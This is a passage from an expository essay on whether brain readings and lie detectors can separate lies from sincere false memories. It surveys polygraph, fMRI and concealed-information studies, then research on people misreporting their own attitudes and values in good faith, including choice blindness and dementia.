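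Some memories that seem lost survive. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026) lists an experiment by Axel Guskjolen and colleagues in which light stimulation of the dentate gyrus restored memories that mice had formed in infancy and forgotten by adulthood. *Cross-stage neural pattern similarity in the hippocampus predicts false memory* reports traces of both the original detail and the false one in the hippocampus of people who had accepted misinformation. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the brain has lost the right one. But Guskjolen's team knew which cells to stimulate because they had labeled them during learning, and a witness's brain has no such labels.

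### The limit on any reading

However good the instrument, it can't recover information that the brain no longer holds. Let *E* be the past event, *B* the present state of the brain and *R* a reading of that brain. The event can affect the reading only through the brain, so

*I*(*E*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*E*; *B*)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This result, known as the data processing inequality, applies to every scanner and every classifier. Investigators can get past the limit only by adding information from elsewhere, such as a photograph of the junction or an earlier copy of the same brain.

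Suppose, as a made-up example, that 30% of false memories leave the brain in a state indistinguishable from one left by a true memory. Even a perfect brain test could then reject at most 70% of false memories without also rejecting true ones. Given 800 true memories and 200 false ones, it could safely reject 140 and accept the other 860, about 93% of which would be true. If the remaining 60 false memories look like typical true ones, the test could reject half of them only by also rejecting about 400 true memories.

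The perfect reader's AUC would be 0.85. It would always rank a detectable false memory below a true one, and would have to guess about the rest, which gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5. More generally, if a share *q* of false memories is indistinguishable from true ones, then

AUC ≤ 1 − *q*/2

A measured AUC therefore sets an upper limit on *q*. Taken at face value, the AUC of 0.59 for hesitant judgments about faces implies that *q* was at most 82% in that experiment. A noisy instrument would lower the AUC even if *q* were zero, so the AUC sets no lower limit, and poor classification alone can't establish a biological limit. Very good classification could rule out a large biological limit for the kind of memory tested.

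The value of *q* is unknown, and it probably depends on how the false memory arose and how old it is. False memories can gain detail as people imagine the event again, while true memories lose detail as they fade. Years later, someone who saw a yield sign and the passer-by who saw a stop sign may both have only a vague image and a firm belief.

Suppose a future instrument could record every relevant detail of the passer-by's brain without adding noise, including the sparse signals that a voxel average hides. If a computer could run the recording as a brain emulation, a simulation detailed enough to think and act as that person would, investigators could ask it about the sign many times. They could restore the same saved state before each question so that no answer affected the next. Averaging the answers would remove random variation between runs but, as with repeated scans, would not strengthen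 a faint trace.

Investigators would also have to learn how to interpret the recording, probably from memories already known to be true or false. If the passer-by's brain never stored the stop sign, or later replaced it, the recording would lack it too. Investigators might still find a memory of reading the news report, which could explain where the yield sign came from but would not show which sign stood at the junction.

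## What deception tests measure, and how sincere falsehoods fare

A lie detector test is meant to show whether the passer-by is trying to deceive anyone, not which sign stood at the junction.

No known bodily or brain signal occurs only when a person lies. According to *Psychobiological Correlates of Instructed Deceptive Responding*, researchers instead measure things that tend to accompany lying. Polygraph examiners measure bodily arousal, and fMRI researchers look for the extra mental effort of withholding one answer and giving another. The concealed information test measures whether a person recognizes details that only someone involved should know, whether or not they lie about them.

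### Arousal and the polygraph

A polygraph records blood pressure, heart rate, breathing and the electrical conductance of the skin, which rises with sweating. The examiner asks relevant questions about the matter under investigation, such as "Did you take the money from the safe?", and control questions about misdeeds that most people have committed, such as "Have you ever stolen anything?" Langleben, Dattilio and Gutheil (2006), in *True lies*, explain that examiners assume everyone has stolen something at some time. They treat a "no" to the control question as a presumed lie and use the response to it as a yardstick. In simplified form, the examiner works out

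*D* = arousal after relevant questions − arousal after control questions

and takes a clearly positive *D* as a sign of deception. The relevant question should trouble a thief more than the control question does. An innocent person can answer the relevant question without lying, so the control question should trouble them more.

Suppose an examiner asks the passer-by whether there was a yield sign at the junction. The passer-by says yes and believes it, so *D* should be negative. The driver's friend gives the same false answer but remembers a stop sign, so the friend should worry more about getting caught. If the polygraph works as intended, the friend fails and the passer-by passes.

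Polygraphs measure arousal, which is an indirect sign of deception. Langleben and colleagues point out that people with antisocial personality disorder, who probably take polygraph tests more often than most people, may react unusually weakly to stress. Opancina, Sebek and Janjic (2024), in *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection*, conclude that polygraphs still flag too many truthful people and miss too many liars for investigators to rely on them alone.

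### Effort and the scanner

In a typical fMRI experiment, participants lie on some trials and tell the truth on others, and researchers compare the two. They assume the truth comes to mind first, so a liar must hold it back while giving another answer. In *Cortical oscillations and event‐related brain potentials*, which used scalp recordings, signs of preparation appeared within a few hundred milliseconds of a cue telling participants they would have to lie. When the question arrived, lying involved more of the brain activity that researchers associate with managing conflict and suppressing a response.

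The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection* (2016) describes a meta-analysis of 23 such studies by Martha Farah and colleagues. Lying most consistently activated parts of the prefrontal cortex, along with the inferior parietal lobe and the anterior insula. No region was active in all or even nearly all of the studies. These areas also help people plan, pay attention and hold information in mind, so activity there does not show that someone is lying.

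The passer-by remembers a yield sign and reports one. They have no competing answer to hold back, so this should take no more effort than reporting a yield sign that was really there.

Accuracy depends a great deal on the task. The MacArthur brief reports accuracies of 71% to 90% for three experiments in which participants pretended to steal an object and then denied it. In *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) used a more natural kind of lie. Their 33 participants saw two ways of dividing money with another person, such as $10 for themselves and $7 for the other, or the reverse. The other person had to choose between the options without seeing the amounts. Participants sent a message such as "Option A will earn you more money than B", and could gain by making it false. Nobody told them when to lie, and they lied on about 55% of trials.

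The researchers trained a classifier on the other participants and gave it two images from each new person, one averaged over their lies and one over their honest messages. It identified which was which 79% of the time. For single messages, its AUC was only 0.57. By the earlier conversion, that means about 55% correct if lies and honest messages are equally common, similar to the face classifier's accuracy on true and false memories. The 79% result is of little use to an investigator, who would need a batch of the person's statements already sorted into two groups.

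Lee and colleagues then tested whether the classifier was detecting deception. In a control task with the same payoffs, the messages said only "I prefer that you choose option A", which is not a claim about what the other person will earn. The classifier separated selfish messages from generous ones about as well as it had separated lies from honest messages (70% for averaged images, and an AUC of 0.55 for single ones). It could not tell a deceptive choice from a merely selfish one. When the researchers retrained it to perform at chance on the control task, the anterior cingulate cortex and superior frontal gyrus still carried some information about lying. A signal more specific to deception may therefore exist, but most of the information the original classifier used was not specific to deception.

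No participant in this experiment sent a false message by mistake. If the retrained classifier tracks deception, it should group a false message with the honest ones when the sender misread the payoffs and recommended the worse option in good faith.

### Recognition

An examiner giving a concealed information test needs a detail that the public does not know. Suppose a thief took a watch from a blue car. The examiner asks what colour the car was and reads out several colours, including blue. All the colours should seem equally plausible to someone who knows nothing about the theft. Someone who was there should react more strongly to blue, even while denying any knowledge of the car or staying silent.

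Examiners can record the reaction from the skin or scalp, or with a brain scanner. When recording from the scalp, they usually look for the P300, a positive voltage 300 to 1,000 milliseconds after something rare and meaningful to the person appears. *Evidence of memory from brain data* describes how researchers mix the crime detail with many irrelevant items and a few targets. Participants must press a special button for the targets, so the targets should always produce a P300. This response shows that the equipment is working and the person is paying attention. Reported accuracy often exceeds 90%, though most of the published work comes from a handful of laboratories.

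With several questions, the test can protect people who know nothing. Suppose there are six questions, each with five possible answers, and the examiner reports knowledge of the crime if the correct answer produces the strongest reaction on at least four. An uninformed person has a one in five chance on each question, so the chance of failing is

15 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8² + 6 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8 + 0.2⁶ ≈ 0.017

or about 1.7%.

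Opancina and colleagues describe a direct comparison in which experts reading fMRI scans were 24% more likely than polygraph experts to find a concealed item. Each of the 28 participants had secretly written down a number between 3 and 8 and tried to hide it during both tests. Because everyone was hiding a number, the comparison doesn't measure how often either method would accuse someone with nothing to hide. Participants could also hardly have been mistaken about a number they had just written down themselves.

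Sincere errors have a different effect here because the result depends on whether the person recognizes the detail, not on whether their answer is true. A witness who has forgotten the blue car may not react to it, and an innocent person with a false memory of a blue car may react just as the thief does.

### The argument from intent

For the polygraph and the fMRI test, the case that sincere errors should pass is short:

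1. At best, the test detects a mismatch between what a person says and what they believe.
2. A sincere error involves no such mismatch.
3. The test should therefore treat a sincere error as it treats a true statement.

The same reasoning predicts that people will fail a lie detection test when they tell the truth by accident. In the earlier example, the driver's friend misremembered the junction and tried to lie about a sign that really was a yield sign. The friend's statement was true but contradicted what the friend believed, so a working lie detector should flag it. Langleben and colleagues accept this consequence, holding that a scan would classify an answer by what the speaker believes, whether or not the answer is true.

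They support the argument with a two-stage model of how people produce statements. In the first stage, which they call reality testing, the brain retrieves information and assembles it into a coherent account, much of it outside awareness. In the second, behavioural control, the speaker consciously decides whether to release the account, suppress it, or replace it with another. Lying can happen only in the second stage. A false memory or delusion arises in the first, and the speaker then releases it as they would a true memory.

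A lie detector that monitors the second stage would therefore find nothing wrong. Langleben and colleagues suggest that scanning the first stage might work better, because they thought true recall involves sensory reactivation and false recall does not. Later experiments showed that false memories can also involve sensory reactivation, so this part of the model is too simple, but the argument about the second stage does not depend on it.

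### Two people who both passed

Langleben and colleagues based their model on a real dispute. Two years after ending almost seven years of treatment, a young woman sued her psychiatrist, alleging that the psychiatrist had sexually abused her while she was under the influence of prescribed medication. The psychiatrist, also a woman, vehemently denied it. Lawyers for both sides requested polygraph tests, although courts in that jurisdiction did not admit them as evidence, and both women passed. They settled out of court for an undisclosed sum, and nobody established what had happened.

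Langleben and colleagues think that the patient and the psychiatrist were both telling the truth as they saw it, and that the patient was probably delusional rather than abused. They base this partly on her psychiatric history. They also cite a pattern of attachment to older women in the treatment notes, but the accused psychiatrist herself noticed this pattern when she reread her notes after the patient had sued.

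The test results fit several other accounts. For example, the psychiatrist may have committed the abuse and lied successfully, or the patient may have invented it and done the same. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of sincere people and 20% of liars pass a polygraph. Both women would then pass 64% of the time if both were sincere (0.8 × 0.8), and 16% of the time if exactly one was lying (0.8 × 0.2). Two passes would therefore quadruple the odds that both were sincere rather than that one was lying. But if both women were sincere in only one in ten such cases, the passes would raise that chance to only about 31%, leaving it more likely that one had lied.

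Proof that both were sincere would not show whose account was accurate. At one point Langleben and colleagues call the patient's pass a "probable false negative", meaning that the polygraph missed a lie. But by their own definition of lying, a sincere patient did not lie, so the pass would not be a false negative.

### Tests on people with delusions

Langleben and colleagues called for controlled experiments on people with delusions, because such people can be certain of something plainly false. They expected results to vary, since patients differ in how firmly they hold a delusion and a patient's conviction can weaken with treatment. Someone who had begun to doubt a delusion but kept asserting it might produce brain activity more like a liar's. If so, doctors could use a lie detector to track a patient's recovery.

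Little research has followed. *Psychosis, Credibility and Polygraph Testing* (Ashcroft, 2026) describes a 2012 study by Hirschmann and Guzner of 23 hospital patients with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder. A senior psychiatrist identified each patient's delusions, and the examiner asked about these and about trivial matters. Seventeen tests produced usable recordings. Patients responded much as other people do on subjects outside their delusions. When they affirmed their delusions, their bodies reacted as though they were telling the truth. A later small study by the same researchers found a similar pattern.

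This is what the argument from intent predicts, but the evidence is limited. Patients could also pass because the polygraph doesn't work well on them, whatever they believe. To rule that out, researchers would have to show that it detects lies by the same patients about something equally emotional. The patients were also taking antipsychotic drugs, which can affect bodily arousal. Ashcroft, a professional polygraph examiner, calls the findings preliminary and warns against treating them as proof that the method is valid for people with psychosis.

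### Lies and false memories in the same experiment

Researchers can use word lists to compare lies and false memories more directly, because a participant can call an unstudied word "old" either by mistake or on purpose. In *Neural Correlates of True Memory, False Memory, and Deception* (Abe, Okuda and colleagues, 2008), participants listened to related words and later judged studied words, related lures and unrelated new words in a scanner. The researchers asked them to lie about half of the studied words and half of the unrelated ones.

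Lying activated the prefrontal cortex, whether participants pretended to know a word or pretended not to. The most useful comparison was between pretending to know a new word and falsely recognizing a lure, because participants claim to know an unstudied word in both cases. The left prefrontal cortex was more active during the pretence, and the right anterior hippocampus was more active during false recognition. This fits the two-stage model, because the false memory involved a region that supports retrieval and the lie involved regions that control behaviour.

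The two conditions also used different words, since participants pretended to know words unrelated to the lists but falsely remembered lures related to them. Some of the hippocampal difference might therefore come from the lures' connection to the studied words rather than from lying. The differences were also between averages, which do not show how well a scan could classify a single answer.

Lee, Au and colleagues (2009), in *Are errors differentiable from deceptive responses when feigning memory impairment?*, compared honest mistakes with deliberate ones. Participants learned a list of words, then took a recognition test on which they sometimes faked a poor memory. Faked answers produced significant activity in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate region and the precuneus, while honest errors produced no significant activity anywhere.

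The experiment is better evidence that faking takes effort than that sincere errors take none, because a comparison can fail to reach significance even when there is activity, if the trials are too few or too varied to detect it. Researchers can ask for as many faked answers as they like, but honest errors occur only when participants happen to make them. Honest errors on a word list can also be lapses or guesses rather than firm false memories.

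Toglia, Schmuller and colleagues (2022), in *Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives on False Memory and Deception*, found evidence against the argument. They used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen in the prefrontal cortex of 33 students. The students first heard eight lists of related words, each missing its theme word. In an ordinary recognition test, they said they had heard about 80% of the theme words. In the second part, the researchers named the missing theme word before each list and told the students to claim later that they had heard it. The students did so 78% of the time, and had probably forgotten some of the instructions.

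Lies produced more prefrontal activity than correct recognition of studied words, as in other experiments. False memories did too, and the researchers found no significant difference in this activity between false memories and lies (p = 0.81). The students took slightly longer over false memories (7.6 seconds) than over lies (7.0 seconds). A lie detector that relied on prefrontal activity or slow answers could therefore flag a sincere error as a lie.

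However, the lies were unusually easy. The researchers told the students exactly which word to lie about and what to say, and the only people the students could have deceived already knew the truth. Toglia and colleagues suggest that lying face to face would take more effort. Their equipment also could not measure activity in the hippocampus, where Abe's team had found a difference between false recognition and pretence.

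Other results from the experiment suggest that prefrontal activity tracked difficulty. Activity was also higher when students forgot a studied word or falsely recognized a word unrelated to any list than when they recognized a word correctly. A theme word seems familiar but may not bring back any memory of hearing it, so a student may have to think hard before calling it old. By this measure, a false memory can take as much effort as an instructed lie, even though the student isn't trying to deceive anyone.

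### False recognition in a recognition test

In *Erroneous classification of false memories as veridical* (2002), Ralf Mertens and John Allen tested whether a scalp-recorded concealed information test would mistake false memories for real ones. Across two experiments, 43 people heard 31 lists of related words. After each list, they saw twelve words on a screen: one from the list, the theme word left out of it, and ten unrelated words. The list word and the theme word were therefore both rare and meaningful, as a crime detail would be for the person who committed the crime.

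For each participant, the researchers averaged the voltages recorded after each kind of word across all the lists. They then used a statistical method designed for individuals to decide whether the participant had recognized that kind of word.

| Kind of word | Classified as recognized | Classified as not recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Studied | 56% | 44% |
| Theme word, never studied | 72% | 28% |
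| Unrelated | 5% | 95% |

The method rarely misclassified unrelated words, so it would usually have cleared people who knew nothing. But it classified theme words as recognized more often than it did words that participants had actually heard. It also missed 44% of the words they had heard, so it was not an especially good test of real memory.

In *Limitations to the detection of deception*, Allen and Mertens (2009) report little sign of a difference between true and false recognition, even in two studies designed to make any difference as easy as possible to detect. A person with a false memory of a crime detail could therefore produce the response that an examiner takes as evidence of guilt. The 2002 analysis concludes that such tests would be little or no use in disputes over whether a memory of abuse is true.

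This is a more direct demonstration than the fMRI experiments provide, because the researchers applied a detection method and counted its verdicts. It also shows that sincere errors do not always pass deception tests. A sincere false memory should help the speaker in a polygraph test, since it looks like honesty, but it can make an innocent person look guilty in a concealed information test.

### Sincere people who fail

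The argument from intent begins with a hypothetical test that detects a mismatch between what a person says and what they believe. Real tests detect arousal or effort, which have many causes besides lying. *Psychobiological Correlates of Instructed Deceptive Responding* mentions uncertainty and a sense of danger, which a truthful person might well feel under interrogation. Someone describing an assault that they sincerely but falsely remember may be badly frightened, and a polygraph cannot show whether the fear comes from the memory or from lying.

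In *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow*, participants carried out a mock theft and answered questions about it in a scanner. The researchers sometimes told them a lie detector was on and sometimes that it was off. Lying increased activity in the left temporal pole and around the right hippocampus only when participants believed the detector could catch them. Beliefs about the test can therefore change the brain activity that goes with a lie.

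The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience describes a 2009 experiment by Joshua Greene and Joseph Paxton which shows that honesty can take effort too. Participants predicted coin flips for money, supposedly in a study of psychic powers. On some trials, they could cheat because they kept their prediction private and only reported afterwards whether it had been right. The researchers identified likely cheats by their improbably high success rates. When these people passed up a chance to cheat and reported a loss, their prefrontal cortex was even more active than when they lied. A lie detector based on prefrontal activity might have classified their honest answers as the lies.

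Lie detection tests can produce many false accusations. Andrew Kozel and colleagues selected people whose lies their fMRI method had already detected, then tested them on a second mock crime, which only some of them committed. The method flagged everyone who had committed it and 67% of those who had not. If investigators used a test with these error rates on 1,000 people, 100 of them lying, it would flag all 100 liars and about 603 truthful people, so only about 14% of those flagged would be lying.

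Fatigue can also affect the results. In *United States v. Semrau*, a fraud case, the defendant tried to use fMRI scans as evidence of his honesty. One of his three sessions had indicated deception, but the company that ran the scans disregarded it, saying he was tired. The court excluded the evidence, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2012. People can also deliberately interfere with deception tests, so passing one is weaker evidence of sincerity.

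The conclusion of the argument therefore needs rewording. A sincere error will not always pass. It should pass about as often as a true statement would if the same person made it with the same confidence, fear and effort:

P(pass | false but believed) ≈ P(pass | true and believed)

If a polygraph fails a third of frightened but truthful people, it should fail about a third of frightened people who are sincerely wrong. A test that measures effort may be an exception, because results from Toglia and colleagues suggest that false memories may take more effort on average than true ones. Such a test might fail people who are sincerely wrong more often than people who remember correctly. But it would be detecting how hard the memory was to recall, so it would also fail people who struggled to remember something that really happened.

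The MacArthur brief likewise says that a statement based on faulty memory may trigger no deception-related activity. It cites Rissman's face experiment as evidence that brain scans reflect what a person believes. But nobody in that experiment was lying, so it does not test whether a lie detector would classify sincere errors as truthful.

### Innocent people who know too much

A concealed information test can also go wrong when a person's memory is perfectly accurate. The low error rate in the example of the blue car assumed that innocent people do not know the answers. Suppose instead that an innocent person has learned them from the police or a newspaper, and that each correct answer now has a 70% chance of producing the strongest reaction. The chance of "failing" by getting at least four out of six becomes

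15 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3² + 6 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3 + 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.74

or 74%, up from 1.7%. The test would be working correctly, because the person does recognize the details. The examiner's mistake would be to infer that they learned them by committing the crime.

The 2015 fMRI study of a mock theft, mentioned earlier, suggests that better recording may not solve this. Its classifiers could not tell participants who had carried out the theft from those who had only planned it or read about it. The camera studies did better, but only with events that participants had attributed to the right person.

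India's Brain Electrical Oscillations Signature (BEOS) test is supposed to detect "experiential knowledge", which a person gains by taking part in an event. In 2008 an Indian court relied partly on a BEOS result when it convicted Aditi Sharma of murdering her fiancé, Udit Bharati. She had sat silently in a cap of electrodes while listening to statements based on the investigators' theory of the crime, such as "I got arsenic from the shop" and "I gave him the sweets mixed with arsenic". Within six months, the same laboratory had provided evidence in two more murder convictions.

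Sharma never had to answer a question, so the test could not have detected a lie. A suspect who had already heard the accusation would find such statements familiar and alarming even if the accusation was false. The court could conclude that she remembered committing the murder only if the test could distinguish that memory from knowledge of the accusation. The classifiers in the mock-theft experiment could not make a similar distinction, even though the researchers knew what each participant had done.

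The same person can also have both a false memory and inside knowledge of the crime. Toglia and colleagues describe internalized false confessions, in which an innocent suspect comes to believe they are guilty after repeated accusations and misleading information from the police. Such a person might pass a polygraph while confessing, because they believe the confession. They might also react to the crime details in a concealed information test, because they learned them during the interrogation. An investigator could easily mistake the two results for independent support for the confession, when the same interrogation would have produced both.

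## How people misreport their own values in good faith

Investigators can check the passer-by's memory of a yield sign against a photograph of the junction, but they have no such record for a statement like "I care more about privacy than about security". That statement describes a lasting preference, which shows up, if at all, across many choices. A person can be sincerely wrong about it, and because they don't intend to deceive, a lie detector should treat the statement as honest.

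A person's behaviour is the obvious check on what they say they value, but it is imperfect. Someone may smoke and still be right that they value their health. The case for an error is stronger when a person's choices contradict their stated values in many situations, including ones where they have time to think and little temptation. Psychologists have mostly studied attitudes (being for or against something) and personality traits rather than values, so the evidence on values is partly indirect.

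### Three ways to answer

Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues (2016), in *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation*, describe three ways people can judge whether a trait applies to them. If someone asks whether you are generous, you might draw on a stored description of yourself as a generous person. You might recall particular occasions, such as lending a friend money, and draw a conclusion from them. Or you might imagine a friend asking for money now and notice what you feel inclined to do. The researchers call this last method introspective computation. Reaction times suggest that people usually start with the stored description.

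Any of these methods can give a wrong answer. The stored description may be years old. The remembered occasions may not be typical, especially since people tend to remember flattering information about themselves. An imagined request may leave out whatever would influence the real decision, such as embarrassment or the size of the loan.

People may also infer their attitudes from their behaviour. According to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, a person without a clear inner sense of an attitude works it out much as an observer would, from their actions and the circumstances. Wood (1982), in *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory*, suggests that the effect of such an inference on later judgments depends on how easily the person can recall their earlier attitude and the information behind it.

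People with amnesia show that an accurate self-description does not require memories of particular events. A patient known as K.C. lost all such memories in a motorcycle accident, which also changed his personality. More than ten years later, his ratings of himself matched his mother's ratings of his current personality, not her ratings of his personality before the accident. He had either updated his stored description without remembering any of the events behind it, or judged himself from scratch each time.

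Juskenaite and colleagues favoured fresh judgment as an explanation for some of these cases, but nobody had tested it directly. They proposed studying people soon after a change of personality, before they could learn about it from their own behaviour or from other people, but knew of no such study in patients. An edited brain emulation would start out without having learned about its change in either way.

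### Old opinions remembered as current ones

People who change their minds often don't notice. PsyBlog's *Our Secret Attitude Changes* describes an experiment that George Goethals and Richard Reckman published in 1973. High school students gave their opinions on several social issues, including busing children to different schools to promote racial integration. A couple of weeks later, some of them discussed busing in a group where a persuasive student, secretly working for the researchers, argued against the others' view.

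After a discussion, students' opinions moved towards the position of one student who took part. The researchers then asked them to recall their original answers and warned that they would check. The students remembered answers close to their new opinions, while students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered theirs accurately. Ordinary forgetting over two weeks therefore cannot explain the mistake.

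Markus (1986), in *Stability and change in political attitudes*, found something similar. Americans who had given their political opinions in 1973 gave them again in 1982 and tried to recall their earlier answers. On most issues, their 1982 opinions predicted the recalled answers better than their actual 1973 answers did. They seem to have started from their present opinions and assumed they had not changed much.

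Part of this result may come from the survey itself. According to Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001), the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some questions varied almost randomly from one interview to the next, and he called such answers "non-attitudes". Zaller and Feldman (1992) describe another view, that people have stable opinions but surveys measure them badly. On either view, a single answer from 1973 is an unreliable record of what someone thought that year, so even a person who remembers their old opinion perfectly might seem to misremember it. This objection doesn't apply to Goethals and Reckman's result, because the answers of the students in their comparison group should have been just as noisy.

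A student who says "I have always opposed busing" after changing sides has a false memory of their own past opinion, though they may be right that they oppose busing now. These experiments therefore show that someone who looks back for signs of a change may not find any, and may sincerely deny that their views have moved. They do not show that people are wrong about their present attitudes.

### Reasons for choices that people never made

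In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and actions. They argued that people explain themselves using a plausible theory of why anyone would act that way, and are right only when the theory happens to be correct.

In one demonstration, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

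Critics thought the conclusion went too far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the effect of position is visible only to someone who compares many shoppers. A single shopper sees one arrangement and makes one choice, so failing to report the effect does not show that people generally lack access to their own thinking. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report thoughts they currently have in mind, for example by thinking aloud while solving a problem. Asking them afterwards why they did something invites them to speculate.

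Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a great deal about their current feelings, evaluations and plans. Their claim therefore applies more to "I voted that way because I value privacy" than to "I value privacy". But if people learn what they value partly by explaining their own choices, a wrong explanation can lead them to misdescribe their values.

By 2006, *Telling More Than We Can Know* was among the most cited articles in consciousness research. But Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) wrote in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that no experimental programme was continuing its work. They offered their own method for detecting when an individual gives a false reason for a particular choice.

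In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it.

Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Even counting everyone who later claimed to have suspected something, the total was no more than 26%. Swaps between similar-looking faces were no harder to spot. The researchers call this failure "choice blindness."

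Some of the participants' reasons had to be false, such as praising a woman's dark hair after choosing a blonde. Others fitted the original choice, such as praising a woman's smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of swapped and real choices.

Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. The interviews are reasonable evidence that most participants were sincere, although someone who kept quiet out of embarrassment might also do so in an interview.

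The method works with other senses too. Hall and colleagues (2010) secretly switched jams and teas that people had just chosen between, and people detected no more than a third of the switches. They missed at least half even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

### Moral positions turned around

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the method on moral opinions, where people have more at stake than in a choice between two jams. They approached 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). Half the participants rated general principles, and the other half rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

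The statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed a version underneath in which two statements had the opposite meaning. For example, "forbidden" might become "permitted", while the participant's rating stayed the same. The experimenter asked participants to read these statements aloud, confirmed each position ("so you do agree that…?"), and then asked them to explain their ratings.

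Participants missed at least half of the reversals, and 69% of participants missed at least one of their two. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged which position each explanation supported. They agreed unanimously that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

Participants may have missed some of the reversals because they had no real opinion to begin with. Consistent with this, people with more extreme ratings were more likely to notice a reversal. But participants still missed 31% of the reversals of ratings at the very ends of the scale, where a 1 had in effect become a 9. People who described their moral convictions as strong were no better at noticing than anyone else.

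People can also give extreme ratings carelessly, so this does not fully answer the objection. Other results are mixed. Politically active people noticed reversals of current issues more often than reversals of general principles, which suggests that involvement with a topic helps. But making the choice more personally relevant did not affect how often younger people noticed a swap, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Weakly held opinions probably explain much, but not all, of choice blindness.

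Hall and his colleagues point out that the objection would also be a problem for anyone who relies on surveys. If an opinion counts as real only when the person who holds it would notice if it were reversed, about half of the answers to a fairly typical questionnaire on prominent issues do not express real opinions.

### Opinions that stayed changed

A person who defends a reversed answer is wrong to say "that is what I answered", but may be right to say "that is what I think" if their opinion has changed. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether opinions change in this way in two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants.

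Participants used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 political statements, on a line from 0 to 100, and how confident they were. They then went over four of their answers with the experimenter, two of which the tablet had moved to the other side of the midpoint. Half the participants only read out where their mark was, while the others also explained why they held that view. Everyone could correct an answer by pressing a button. They rated the same statements again a few minutes later and after about a week.

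Participants accepted about half of the false answers in each experiment. The table shows how often their later answers fell on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original ones.

| | First experiment, minutes later | First experiment, a week later | Second experiment, minutes later | Second experiment, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer accepted | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
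| False answer corrected | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Answer not altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

The top row probably exaggerates the effect. Participants chose which false answers to correct, and they had been less confident of the opinions behind the ones they accepted (in the first experiment, an average of 56 out of 100, against 70 for the ones they corrected). Those less confident opinions might have drifted more anyway. Comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones is fairer, because the tablet chose at random which to alter. In the first experiment, altered opinions had moved 12.8 points further towards the false answer than unaltered ones after a few minutes, but only 4.6 points further after a week. In the second, the differences were 12.1 and 7.3 points.

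The false feedback therefore caused a real but modest change that lasted at least a week. Politeness is unlikely to explain this, since participants were by then filling in a new questionnaire, although some may have tried to stay consistent with what they had told the experimenter.

Giving reasons made the change larger. Among people who accepted a false answer, those who had explained it moved about ten points further in the next few minutes than those who had only read it out. The length of the explanation made no clear difference. People who scored higher on a short test of analytical thinking corrected more of the false answers, but people who were more involved in politics did not correct more.

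Some participants thus began with a false belief about their own opinion, argued for it, and ended up closer to holding it. Such a report can be false at first and become truer because the person made it. The passer-by's testimony, by contrast, has no effect on which sign stood at the junction.

### A self-description that is out of date

People with dementia can be wrong about what they are like now, which is closer to misreporting their present values. In *Preserved Knowledge of Self in a Case of Alzheimer's Dementia*, Klein, Cosmides and Costabile (2003) describe a woman, K.R., whose ratings of her own personality disagreed with how her daughter and a professional caregiver saw her at the time, but agreed with how her daughter and son-in-law remembered her before the illness. She rated her daughter accurately, but not the caregiver, whom she had known for only two and a half years. The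 researchers concluded that she had kept her old knowledge about people, including herself, but could no longer update it.

Rankin, Baldwin and colleagues (2005), in *Self awareness and personality change in dementia*, looked for the same pattern in groups. They studied 12 people with frontotemporal dementia, which often changes personality early on, 10 with early Alzheimer's disease, and 11 healthy older adults. Participants rated their own current personality on eight traits, such as cold-heartedness and dominance. A close relative rated each participant's current personality and their personality before the illness. For healthy participants, the earlier rating described them before retirement or five years earlier.

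| Group | Self-rating closer to the past personality | Self-rating closer to the current personality | About equally close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontotemporal dementia | 6 traits | 0 traits | 2 traits |
| Alzheimer's disease | 4 traits | 2 traits | 2 traits |
| Healthy | 0 traits | 4 traits | 4 traits |

Some of the gaps were large. On a scale where ten points is one standard deviation in the general population, people with frontotemporal dementia rated themselves 20.7 points less aloof than their relatives now rated them, but only 1.3 points more aloof than their relatives remembered them being before the illness. This close match with their old personalities also makes it unlikely that the patients found the questionnaire too hard and answered at random.

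However, the relatives' ratings of the past also rely on memory. Markus's results suggest that people remember the past as more like the present than it was, which would make the relatives understate the change. But a family distressed by an illness might idealize the person they knew before it.

The results may also reflect self-flattery. The illness mostly changed people for the worse, so an out-of-date self-description would look much the same as a flattering one. Patients with frontotemporal dementia overrated their good qualities and underrated their bad ones, whereas healthy participants were slightly too modest.

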